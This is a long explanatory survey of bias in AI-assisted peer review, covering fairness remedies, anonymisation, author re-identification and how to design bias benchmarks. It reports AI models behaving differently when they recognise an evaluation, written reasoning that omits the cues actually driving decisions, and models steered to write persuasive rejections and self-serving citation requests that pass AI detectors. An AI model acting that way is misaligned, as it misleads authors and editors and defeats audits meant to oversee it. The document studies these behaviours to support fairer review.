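A reviewer is supposed to find reasons before reaching a verdict, but controlled generation makes it easy to reverse the order. According to Wu and colleagues, early meta-review systems predicted whether a paper would be accepted and then wrote a meta-review to match. Shen and colleagues suggest a similar use for MReD, in which an area chair who leans towards accepting a borderline paper could request the structure "abstract | strength | decision", and one who leans towards rejecting it could request "abstract | weakness | suggestion". The same reviews would then produce a text that gives only the paper's strengths or only its weaknesses.

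Predicting the verdict first and then writing a meta-review to match can hide a bias as well as add one. Suppose the step that predicts the verdict gives some weight to the author's university. The second step receives only "reject" and the reviews, and writes about missing baselines or unclear notation, which nearly every paper has to some degree. The meta-review never mentions the university, so searching its text for signs of favouritism would find none. An audit would have to change the university and check whether the predicted verdict changes.

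A reviewer can also tell a model what to conclude. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, had three older models review 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, half of which had been accepted. They then repeated the reviews, telling the models to recommend rejection and give a low score. The average scores out of 10 were as follows.

| Model | ICLR: ordinary / told to reject | NeurIPS: ordinary / told to reject |
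|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.54 / 4.03 | 5.51 / 4.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.37 / 3.17 | 4.72 / 3.24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.48 / 3.10 | 4.89 / 3.16 |

The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash at ICLR include a second figure, 3.82, for the same condition. The lower figure fits better with the remark that both Gemini models gave many papers a 3. The average fell in every case, whichever figure is correct.

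Telling a model to give low scores lowered its scores and also moved them closer together. For Gemini 2.0 Flash at ICLR, the standard deviation fell from 1.11 to 0.44, which made the scores much less useful for distinguishing better papers from worse ones. If one reviewer gave this instruction only for a rival's papers, those papers would lose more than a point on average, several times the effect of a famous university in the counterfactual audits. Authors can also influence an AI reviewer through the text they submit, and the three models differed in how strongly they responded.

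Low scores do more damage if the reasons given for them are convincing. *Evaluating the potential risks of employing large language models in peer review* (*Clinical and Translational Discovery*, 2025) describes a test in which Claude 2.0 wrote reviews and rejection recommendations for 20 manuscripts. The study found that the model's ordinary reviews lacked depth, but it was very good at writing convincing comments in favour of rejection. It could also write plausible requests to cite unrelated papers, which a dishonest reviewer could use to collect citations. GPTZero, a program for detecting AI text, classified 82.8% of the responses as human-written.

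Twenty manuscripts are a small sample, and better models and detectors now exist. But better models would probably write more persuasive rejections, unless their developers train them to refuse such requests. An editor who reads only the finished review can't easily tell whether the model recommended rejection because of the flaws it found or was told to recommend rejection from the start. Requiring reviewers to disclose their use of AI wouldn't reveal this either, unless they also had to disclose the instructions they gave the model.

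### One setting for every paper

Human reviewers' tastes partly cancel out across a conference. Suppose reviewers' feelings about theory papers shift their scores by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If 900 different reviewers assess 300 theory papers, three to a paper, their tastes will typically shift the average score of those papers by only about 0.5/√900, or 0.02 points. But if one organiser with a typical dislike of theory writes the instructions for a model that reviews all 300, every paper could lose half a point. The organiser may not notice, because a request for "strong experimental evidence" sounds like a quality standard.

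A technical choice, such as how to fit the weights, can also tilt a review. Taechoyotin and Acuna based the fitted weights in REMOR on only 130 comparisons between reviews, and they tried several fitting methods. The one they chose predicted people's preferences best and gave criticism essentially no weight. Two others predicted preferences somewhat less well and gave criticism about 1.4 and 1.5 of the nine points. The same comparisons could therefore have produced a model trained with or without a reward for criticism, and the difference would affect every paper the model reviewed.

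## Using control to reduce bias, and the case for hiding author identity

Developers could use the same controls to make reviews fairer, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether they reduce author bias in peer review. Most of the evidence on fairness instructions and changes to a model's activations comes from hiring and university admissions. Audits of AI reviewers have included papers without authors' names, so there is evidence from peer review itself on hiding names.

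### Telling a model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on hiring, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. They gave models real CVs, changed only the details that signalled race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. In this simple test the instructions seemed to work, with gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models.

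They then added details that a real employer's prompt might contain, such as the company's name, location and culture. The fairness instructions stayed the same, but the racial gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but bias returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (That last test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) Conferences are selective too, and a review prompt may well include that information.

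Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got worse results with two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models accepted or rejected invented applicants whose names suggested one of four racial groups. For each set of qualifications, Nguyen and Tan compared the four decisions:

bias score = 100 × average standard deviation of the four decisions (1 = accept, 0 = reject)

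The score is 0 if the name never matters and 50 if it always splits the groups two against two. In hiring, Gemma scored 8.55, so the decision depended on the name for about 17 to 20% of profiles. Telling it not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised the score to 20.34, or 41 to 47% of profiles. Other instructions lowered the score to 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. Llama accepted nearly every job applicant after the same kind of instruction.

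A current model would probably not reject everyone because of one sentence. But the larger models Karvonen and Marks tested also reacted unpredictably, so a conference couldn't assume that an instruction that works in one prompt will work in another. There is less evidence on lending. An earlier study, the source of some of their scenarios, found that fairness instructions worked on credit decisions, but it used one-paragraph descriptions without the added detail that caused problems in hiring.

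Instructions may work better when they give the model a specific task. The closest evidence from peer review concerns thoroughness rather than fairness. When Alharbi told two models to check a paper's claims against its results, tables and figures, the share of planted errors they found rose from 12.1% to only 22.2%.

### Guidance while the model chooses words

In 2021, when few models followed instructions reliably, Schick, Udupa and Schütze proposed a method called self-debiasing. A program calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, first normally (p) and then after a sentence announcing that the text will be, for example, discriminatory (p′). If the announcement makes a word more likely, the program reduces its normal probability:

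new probability ∝ p · e^(−λ(p′ − p))

The constant λ sets how strongly the program lowers a word's probability. Suppose the probability that a model writes "derivative" next is 4%, but rises to 10% after a statement that the reviewer looks down on little-known universities. With λ at 10, the program multiplies the 4% by e^(−0.6), or 0.55, which leaves about 2.2% before rescaling.

DExperts, a method from the same year, uses two additional models, one trained on desirable text and the other on undesirable text. It favours words that are more probable under the first model than under the second.

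Both methods suit text that is offensive in itself, such as insults, but a biased review may contain no objectionable sentences. "The novelty is limited" can be fair criticism of one paper and unfair to another, and a program that suppresses the phrase will remove it from both reviews. DExperts would also need a collection of reviews labelled as biased, which would be hard to make. Manzoor and Shah could detect a bias in the wording of ICLR reviews but couldn't tell which words reflected it.

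### Removing race and gender from the activations

Later researchers moved the correction inside the model. Karvonen and Marks used short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders to find a direction u for each attribute, much as a developer would find one for "critical" reviews. While the model reads a CV, a program changes each activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If Black and White candidates produce average values of 1 and 3, the program sets the value to 2 for everyone and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It does this at every layer and for every fragment of text.

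In the four open models, this usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the models had to infer race from the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. On a broad test of knowledge, the models' scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points out of 100. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so a conference that rents a commercial model can't apply it without the company's help.

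Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They searched Gemma's activations for the part that represented race and replaced its values with the average across applicants, which reduced the bias score by 37 to 57%. The representation they found in the admissions task also helped in hiring, but the correction could fail when they changed only the format of the admissions prompt. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer, which may be why their correction generalized better.

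A version for peer review would need a direction for prestige, which a developer would have to find by giving the model the same papers with different universities listed. Comparing real papers from famous and little-known universities would produce a direction that also represented larger experiments or more polished English, and removing it could make the model worse at judging quality. One direction may not be enough, since a famous author, a famous university and a long publication record are different cues. Because the program edits every fragment, removing a direction for gender could also harm the review of a medical trial that compares women with men.

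### A penalty for scoring the same paper differently

Another approach is to train the model to ignore the author. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. A later work, *Counterfactual fairness* (2020), adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

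loss = (1 − λ) · error + λ · unfairness

For a review model, the error could be the squared difference between its score and the human score, and the unfairness could be the squared difference between its scores for two copies of a paper with different author lines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human reviewers give papers from famous universities 6.4 and equally good papers from little-known ones 5.6. Without a penalty, a model that sees the names learns the whole gap of 0.8. With the penalty, the loss is smallest when the gap is

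0.8 × (1 − λ) / (1 + 3λ)

| λ | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 |

At λ = 1 the gap disappears, but the loss no longer depends on accuracy, so the model could minimise it by giving every paper the same score.

The penalty has to change smoothly as training adjusts the model. A whole-number score doesn't, so a developer would use the soft rating instead. Because the penalty would act only on scores, the model could still write a harsher review for one of the two copies.

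This method needs the author information only during training, and the developer can also apply it to copies that differ in something other than the author. For example, *Style over Substance?* used confident and cautious versions of the same papers, and a penalty on such pairs could reduce a bias related to wording, which hiding names doesn't address. Swapping only the author line covers less than the definition by Kusner and colleagues. If the author had really worked at a poorer university, the paper itself might have contained fewer experiments, and the penalty doesn't correct for that.

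### Checklists, and evidence before the score

A checklist makes the model answer the same questions about every paper. The survey by Wu and colleagues mentions a method by Zeng and colleagues that uses a checklist, in several stages, to combine reviewers' opinions into a meta-review. The survey does not present this method as a remedy for bias. A version meant to reduce bias could require the model to support each answer with a passage from the paper and to give a score only at the end.

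There is some evidence that this order matters. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, used 98 research outputs from the allied health professions that specialists had reviewed and scored from 1 to 4. They had models review each output with and without the specialists' score in the prompt. The models didn't simply copy the score, but when seeing the score corrected a model's mistake, the reasons in its review tended to change too. If a university's name suggests a low score before the model has considered the evidence, the reasons could shift in the same way. Preiss and Yang didn't test whether asking for the evidence first prevents this.

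The wording of the guidelines matters too. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) compares reviews written under the official NeurIPS guidelines and under deliberately bad ones. In one example, the bad guidelines produced a strong accept even though the review listed missing code, limited theory and inconsistent results. The official guidelines produced a weak accept that fitted the review's criticisms. Tying a score to stated evidence leaves less room for an author's status to influence it, though the comparison didn't examine author identity.

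But a model can give neutral reasons for a biased decision, so a completed checklist could look fair even when the review is biased. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

### Why results from hiring may not carry over

Preference training may have done less to discourage favouritism towards famous universities than bias based on race or gender. An instruction to ignore "demographic characteristics" might not reduce this favouritism at all, and an instruction to ignore prestige would conflict with the view that an author's record is useful evidence.

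Papers are also much longer than the texts in these experiments. Karvonen and Marks left out CVs of more than 12,000 characters, or a few pages. The author line is a tiny part of a long manuscript, so it might matter less than a name on a CV, but a fairness instruction might matter less too. In hiring, adding a description of the company was enough to make the instructions fail. Finally, the hiring models only had to answer yes or no, whereas a review contains many judgments, and a correction could remove bias from the score but leave it in the criticism.

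### The case for removing the names

Howell and colleagues argue that conferences and journals should remove the author's identity instead of trying to correct the model's response to it. A model receives only the text it is given, so an organiser can delete the names and verify that they are gone, whereas a human reviewer may recognise a project from a talk or look up the title. If two authors submitted the same text, the model would receive the same input for both, so any difference between their scores would be due to chance.

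None of the other remedies offers such a guarantee. Hiding names works on commercial models, takes almost no effort and doesn't require anyone to find a prestige direction or choose λ. It removes the cues for gender, race and university together, including combinations that no audit has tested. A conference that relied on an instruction instead would need to run a new audit whenever it changed its prompt or model.

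The human trials give little sign that hiding author names makes reviewers worse at judging papers. According to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?*, neither blind nor open review strongly predicted which of 530 conference submissions would later succeed. The model that Howell and colleagues tested recommended rejection somewhat more often when it saw no author, but a conference can adjust for harshness that applies to every paper.

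Hiding an author's identity takes more than deleting the author line. Alharbi also removed the acknowledgements, because they can name institutions, and the reference lists, because authors cite themselves. Without the references, though, it is harder for a model to check whether a paper properly credits earlier work. Web search involves a similar tradeoff, because it can help a model judge novelty but can also reveal who the authors are.

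### Models that recognise the author

Deleting every name from a paper may not hide who wrote it. GPT-4o-mini recognised who wrote six of the ten papers used by Howell and colleagues, even though it had no internet access and the journal published the papers after the model's training data ended. The titles and names were already in that data from preprints, working papers and press coverage. Altering the titles and abstracts solved the problem for the audit, but a conference can't rewrite its submissions without changing what it is judging.

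Identifying authors used to require specially trained models. Matsubara and Singh (2020) trained models to infer an anonymous paper's authors, their institutions and the institutions' countries. The model in *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues, 2022) used the text and the names in the bibliography to attribute up to 73% of papers to the right author in collections with as many as 2,000 authors.

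General models can now try to identify a paper's author from much less information. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B the titles and abstracts of papers newer than its training data, with five candidate names for each paper. The model ranked the real author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 researchers who each judged five papers.

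The contrast with people is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers did worse than random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. Perhaps the wrong candidates seemed more plausible to them than the real author. The model's advantage also depended on who the other candidates were. In one version with closely matched experts, its shortlist averaged 2.78 of the five names and included the real author 51% of the time, compared with 56% for a random shortlist of that size. The model may therefore have recognised research areas more than individuals.

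*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Models were given a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 46% of arXiv papers published after its training data ended. Papers with several authors give a model more chances to be right, but it still has to come up with a name itself. It also identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 ICML reviews from 2020. Those reviews had never been public, so the model can't have memorised them.

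Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 78% of public reviews by people it rated as well known to it, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown. Hiding names therefore works best for authors the model can't recognise from their writing. Suppose a model adds 0.4 points to famous authors' scores and recognises 60% of their papers without names, but none by little-known authors. Hiding names would then reduce the average gap from 0.4 to 0.24 points.

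These studies show that a model can name a paper's author when asked, but nobody seems to have tested whether it uses this knowledge when it scores the paper. If it does, changing the model's activations might reduce bias that deleting names can't, since the correction by Karvonen and Marks also worked when race was only implied. Rewriting papers with AI is less promising, because Desai and colleagues found that it protects authors only partly, and Li and colleagues found that it can raise a paper's score.

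### What averaging over author lines removes

A conference could also show a model the same paper under several author lines and average the scores. In an invented example, papers X and Y both deserve a 6.0. X is on a fashionable topic and uses confident wording, while Y is on an unfashionable topic and uses cautious wording, for which the model takes off half a point.

| Author line shown | Paper X | Paper Y |
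|---|---|---|
| Famous university | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Middle-ranked university | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Little-known university | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.5 |

Every paper gets the same three lines, so the average no longer depends on where the authors really work. If X came from the famous university and Y from the little-known one, averaging would reduce the gap between them from 1.1 points to 0.5. The remaining half-point comes from topic and style, and adding more universities to the table wouldn't change it.

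Now suppose the universities are swapped. With their real author lines, X would get 5.7 and Y 5.8, so the two biases would almost cancel out. Averaging removes the bias that helped Y but leaves the one that hurt it, so X now leads by half a point. Removing one bias can therefore make a particular comparison less fair, even though it removes the advantage of a famous university across the conference.

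The same applies to hiding names. The models tested by Ghosh and colleagues focused on appendices even though the papers carried no names. A conference could also average over confident and cautious versions of a paper, if the rewriting didn't change its claims. It couldn't do this for topic, because changing a paper's topic would make it a different paper.

Averaging also has little advantage over deleting the author line. For the two models Alharbi tested, the average of the high-prestige and low-prestige scores was within about 0.02 points of the score without an author. Averaging also requires several reviews instead of one. It is more useful as a check, because a wide spread between the scores shows that the model is reacting to the names.

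### Overcorrection and the choice of a target

Correcting for bias can create bias in the other direction. The gaps Karvonen and Marks found in hiring consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. They suspected that language about diversity in Meta's company description was partly responsible, but removing it hardly changed the result. All their main tests included an anti-bias instruction, so we can't tell from them whether the instruction caused these gaps. *Justice in Judgment* describes a few similar cases in reviewing, in which a model guessed that a paper from a lesser-known institution might be the author's first and scored it slightly higher.

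Another danger is that a system closes a gap by removing criticism that authors need. Suppose 20% of papers in each of two groups really do lack novelty, and a model criticises the novelty of 20% of one group's papers and 30% of the other's. Suppressing all criticism of novelty would close the gap, but it would also remove valid comments on the unoriginal papers. That loss could be serious because models already have trouble with weaknesses, which Preiss and Yang found their models' reviews covered less reliably than the strengths named by specialists. For a similar reason, Nguyen and Tan reported each correction's effect on the overall acceptance rate alongside its bias score, which revealed the instructions that led to blanket rejections.

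Someone also has to decide what counts as fair. Suppose one group's papers deserve an average score of 6.0 and another's deserve 5.7, because the second group can afford fewer experiments, and human reviewers' prejudice widens the gap to 0.5. Requiring the same score for the same text, whoever wrote it, leaves a gap of 0.3. Requiring equal averages adds 0.3 to every paper from the second group, so identical papers from different groups would get different scores. A disparity difference of zero keeps the full human gap of 0.5, including the 0.2 that comes from prejudice.

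These rules conflict, and no experiment can show which one to use. A developer who sets λ or picks a direction to remove may be choosing between them for every conference that uses the model, without authors or organisers knowing. Hiding names leaves fewer such settings to choose, but it also commits the conference to one rule, treating identical texts alike, even if an author's record would have helped to predict which results will hold up.

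## What a bias benchmark for scientific review would need to measure

A conference that hides names, edits a model's activations or averages over author lines needs a way to check that the method worked. Wu and colleagues think this calls for bias benchmarks made for science. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Several exist for social bias, but they don't test for bias in scientific review.

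### What general bias benchmarks test

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions, generated from 325 templates about stereotypes in nine categories, such as age, gender, race and religion. In one, a girl and a boy stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The short version gives no further information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A longer version adds that one child finds the class too easy and the other is afraid of failing. A biased model will tend to pick the girl in the short version, and in the long version it will make more mistakes when the facts contradict the stereotype. The models tested in 2021 were on average up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer agreed with the stereotype.

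Part of this design would suit peer review. The short version resembles a borderline paper, where the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the long version resembles a paper with a clear error that should outweigh any impression of its author. But BBQ's questions are a few sentences long and concern stereotypes familiar in the United States. They don't cover universities, publication records, research topics or methods, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still score papers from Harvard higher. A paper's score also has no answer key, so a benchmark for reviewing has to compare versions of the same paper.

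*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four bias benchmarks, including StereoSet and WinoBias, and found that they often lack a clear account of what they measure. A benchmark for peer review could easily have the same problem. "Prestige bias" could mean favouring a university's name, the topics its researchers work on or the polished English they write. Testing each of these requires a different change to the manuscript, and a developer could learn little about what to fix from a single score that combined them.

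### Why testing associations isn't enough

Asking a model what it associates with a university takes much less computation than generating thousands of reviews, but it is a useful substitute only if those associations predict the model's decisions. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They made embeddings more or less biased, for example by moving "she" closer to "housekeeper". They then measured the bias in systems that used those embeddings to detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of models, they found no reliable correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the systems.

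Later work suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the two measures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using the same words for both and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes the reverse, a strong correlation that disappeared when the two measures used different datasets. An association test may therefore predict biased behaviour in one task but not in another.

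Current models show a similar gap between associations and decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the upper class and some common. When forced to guess, seven models clearly linked the upper-class names with prestigious schools and universities. The models then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. For five models, the effect of the surname was demonstrably smaller than 0.10 standard deviations, and the other three showed no consistent preference for upper-class names.

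The correlation between association and decision across the eight models was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The candidates also came with four clear pieces of evidence, which left less room for a name to matter than a long, ambiguous manuscript would. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the synthetic CVs of Howell and colleagues as a measure of bias in reviewing. A benchmark has to measure the reviews and decisions themselves.

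### The same paper with different authors

The basic test is a counterfactual audit, in which the AI reviews each paper with a famous university as the affiliation and again with a little-known one. The two main measures are the score gap, which is the average score with the famous university minus the average score with the little-known one, and the flip rate, which is the share of papers whose accept or reject outcome changes.

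As with scores, some outcomes change after any edit, so the benchmark should compare the flip rate with the rate when two equally famous universities are swapped. It should also count flips in each direction. A 12% flip rate could mean that 9% of papers lose acceptance under the little-known university and 3% gain it, a net loss of 6 percentage points, or that 6% lose it and 6% gain it, with no net effect.

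A benchmark also needs to test the attributes in combination. Howell and colleagues found that the gap between women and men depended on the university, which separate tests of gender and prestige would have missed. Similarly, a low score for a paper from the University of Lagos could reflect bias against the university or against Nigeria, and separating the two requires testing both well-known and little-known universities in each country. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that none of the earlier studies it reviews fully crossed prestige with country.

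Testing combinations of attributes increases the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and with 40 it is 87%. After Howell and colleagues corrected for this, most of their combined effects were no longer statistically significant. Testing combinations also requires more data. In a balanced design with two levels of each attribute, detecting that the gender gap differs between universities takes about four times as many reviews as detecting an overall gender gap of the same size.

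### The same claims in different forms

A benchmark can test how a paper's wording affects its score in much the same way, but a rewrite, unlike a change of university name, may accidentally strengthen or weaken a scientific claim. People who know the field should therefore check a sample of the rewritten papers before anyone interprets a difference in scores. The confident and cautious versions in *Style over Substance?* are a model for such a test.

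Scores also depend on the format in which a model receives the paper. When Alharbi gave two models the figures as well as the text, Pixtral-Large's scores rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 0.5 to 0.9, although both models found fewer errors. Half of the reviews written from the text alone described figures that the models had never received. A benchmark should therefore use the same format as the conference's own system, and use it for every author.

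### The text of the review

Two reviewers can both give a paper a 6 while one is friendly and the other demands three more experiments. Area chairs read the text, so the benchmark should measure bias in the text as well as in the scores.

Tone is the easiest part to measure. Fichtl and colleagues searched reviews of ICLR papers for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution", and found them in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama 4 Scout, 16 of 50 by GPT-5 and 44 of 192 by people. Reviews with the same tone can still demand different evidence. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions and found that complaints about too few comparisons with existing methods were more common in the models' reviews, while concerns about computing costs were more common in those by people. A benchmark would need to count remarks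 about resources separately, because they can be openly prejudiced, like some of Gemini's comments on African universities in *Justice in Judgment*.

Each count gives a gap of the same form:

text gap = rate in reviews with a little-known author − rate in reviews of the same papers with a famous author

Counting phrases can misclassify comments, since "not a significant contribution" contains the praise "significant contribution". A second model can classify the comments instead, but it may have the same biases as the reviewer. Researchers should therefore give it the comments without the author line and compare its labels with those of people and other models. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of review quality, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge and made both comparisons.

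### Which papers to include, and which stages

Most papers in a benchmark should be near the acceptance threshold, because a small bias rarely changes the outcome for a very good or very bad paper. They should also be unpublished, unlike the journal articles that Howell and colleagues used. Alharbi's sample is closer to this, with 50 clear acceptances, 50 borderline papers and 50 clear rejections, plus a few recovered manuscripts.

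Alharbi also identified a problem with using public conference papers to compare human and model reviews. The public file for an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is the final version, which the authors may have corrected after review, while the file for a rejected paper is the version the reviewers read. A model given these files may therefore review a better manuscript than the human reviewers did, but only for accepted papers. Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for the earlier versions and recovered only 16. A conference building a benchmark could avoid the problem by saving every manuscript as submitted.

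Most existing tests use machine learning papers, but a model may rely more on prestige in fields where a reader can't easily check the work. Researchers have begun to study other fields, such as finance and accounting. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that a model's score predicted publication in a top finance journal even after adjustment for the authors' reputation. This shows that the score contained information about the paper, but not that it was unbiased.

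The benchmark should also follow each paper to the final decision, because bias can arise after reviewers have scored it. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied human reviews and decisions for 10,416 borderline ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap arose when area chairs made their decisions, while the reviewers' scores showed no gap that survived statistical correction. It was 3.4 points when a preprint had made the authors identifiable, and 0.2 points when it hadn't.

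At this stage, a benchmark for a chain of models would need to measure the gap in decisions among papers with equally good reviews. Alharbi's experiment included a model acting as editor, whose decisions agreed with the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6. But the models' scores averaged more than 7 even for rejected papers, so that rule would accept nearly everything. A useful test of the chain needs reviewers whose scores vary.

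### Human reviews of the same manuscripts

To calculate a disparity difference, researchers also need human reviews of the same altered papers. Howell and colleagues call such a matched comparison the natural next step. The organisers would randomly assign each human reviewer one version of a paper, listing either a famous or a little-known university, and the models would review both versions.

Measuring the gap in human reviews would be expensive but feasible. Suppose people's scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 points (80% power) would require about 880 reviews of each version, or roughly 1,800 in total. If many runs had already measured the model's gap precisely, the same number of human reviews would be enough to detect a 0.2-point difference between the model's gap and the human gap.

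A large conference collects far more reviews than that, but its reviewers would have to see invented authors. Double-blind rules forbid this, and it would be unfair to the real authors if the scores counted. The organisers could commission extra reviews that play no part in the decision, but these, like the abstract ratings that Nielsen and colleagues collected, might not show how people behave when a decision depends on their scores.

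### Papers and tests that the model recognises

If a model recognises a manuscript, information about the real author can weaken the effect of the invented author line. Using papers newer than the model's training data reduces this risk. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, took their papers from two days in 2026, both later than the training data of every model they used. But a model may still recognise a new paper from an earlier preprint, so the benchmark should also test, in a separate conversation, whether each model can name who wrote each paper, and report the gaps separately for recognised and unrecognised papers.

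A public benchmark will also become less useful with time, because its papers can end up in training data. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, accepts this and suggests that others repeat the method on new papers. A model with web search can also find the original paper online and see what the researchers changed.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that mentioning gender or phrasing a prompt as a test question made six open models choose "they" more often and "he" less often. Small changes to the prompts of earlier studies often shifted or even reversed the bias those studies had reported. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested this more directly and found that, on a task involving donations, telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced their measured bias.

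In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested how to disguise a bias audit. They had five current models rank applicants for jobs, loans and medical care. When four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked them all equal. When asked about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of bias in 89% of cases. The models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties aren't evidence of a hidden racial preference. When the applications also differed in quality, the models described the request as a bias test only 2% of the time.

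A review model normally sees one manuscript at a time, which hides the comparison from it. The author line should also look ordinary, because a manuscript whose author declares zero publications in top venues, as in one test in *Justice in Judgment*, may look like an experiment. Researchers can check whether signs of a test affect the reviews by repeating some of them with an explicit notice that they are part of an evaluation. If the notice shrinks the gap, the model behaves differently when told it is being tested, and the result without the notice is the better guide to normal use.

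Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial gaps of known size to their data to test whether their analysis would detect them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Without such a check, a finding of no bias may only mean that the benchmark is too small to detect it.

### How many papers

Howell and colleagues found that the rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2% when the paper came from a little-known university. The standard formula gives the number of independent reviews needed in each group to detect such a rise with 80% power:

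n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.067 and p₂ = 0.072, the result is about 41,000 reviews per group.

The number is so large partly because two groups of different papers differ by chance in how good they are. A paired design removes this variation by reviewing each paper under both universities. Papers with the same outcome both times don't affect the estimated difference, and only those whose outcome changes add noise. If d is the share of papers whose outcome changes, the number of papers needed is

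N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.005²) / 0.005²

| Papers whose outcome changes | Papers needed, each reviewed twice |
|---|---|
| 12.9% (two reviews of a paper agree no more often than chance) | 41,000 |
| 3% | 9,400 |
| 1.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.5% (every change is in the same direction) | 1,600 |

Pairing helps most when the model is consistent. If its verdicts on the same paper were unrelated, pairing would save nothing.

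Using borderline papers further reduces the number needed, because the effect on them is probably larger. If prestige shifts acceptance by 5 points and 20% of outcomes change, about 620 papers are enough. *Justice in Judgment* had 126 accepted and 126 rejected papers. At the same rate of change, a test on 126 papers can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more, and every difference the paper reported was smaller than that.

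Running the model many times on a few papers doesn't solve the problem. For K papers with R pairs of reviews each, the uncertainty in the average score gap is

(standard error)² = τ²/K + σ²/(K × R)

Here σ is the random noise in one pair of reviews, and τ is how much the true gap varies from paper to paper. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose σ is 0.5 points and τ is 0.2.

| Papers | Pairs of reviews per paper | Standard error |
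|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.063 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.024 |

The first and last rows use the same number of reviews, but the design with 500 papers is almost three times as precise. Increasing the number of runs on the ten papers a hundredfold hardly improves precision.

This is the main limitation of the audit by Howell and colleagues. They collected 40,000 answers per prestige group for each prompt, close to the 41,000 in the calculation, but all the answers concern the same ten papers. Their margins of error account for differences between author names, but not for how the effect of prestige might vary across other papers.

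### What inserted errors can add

A score gap shows that a model treats two versions of a paper differently, but not which of its reviews is more accurate. Researchers can partly check accuracy by inserting errors into a paper, because they then know what is wrong with it regardless of what human reviewers thought.

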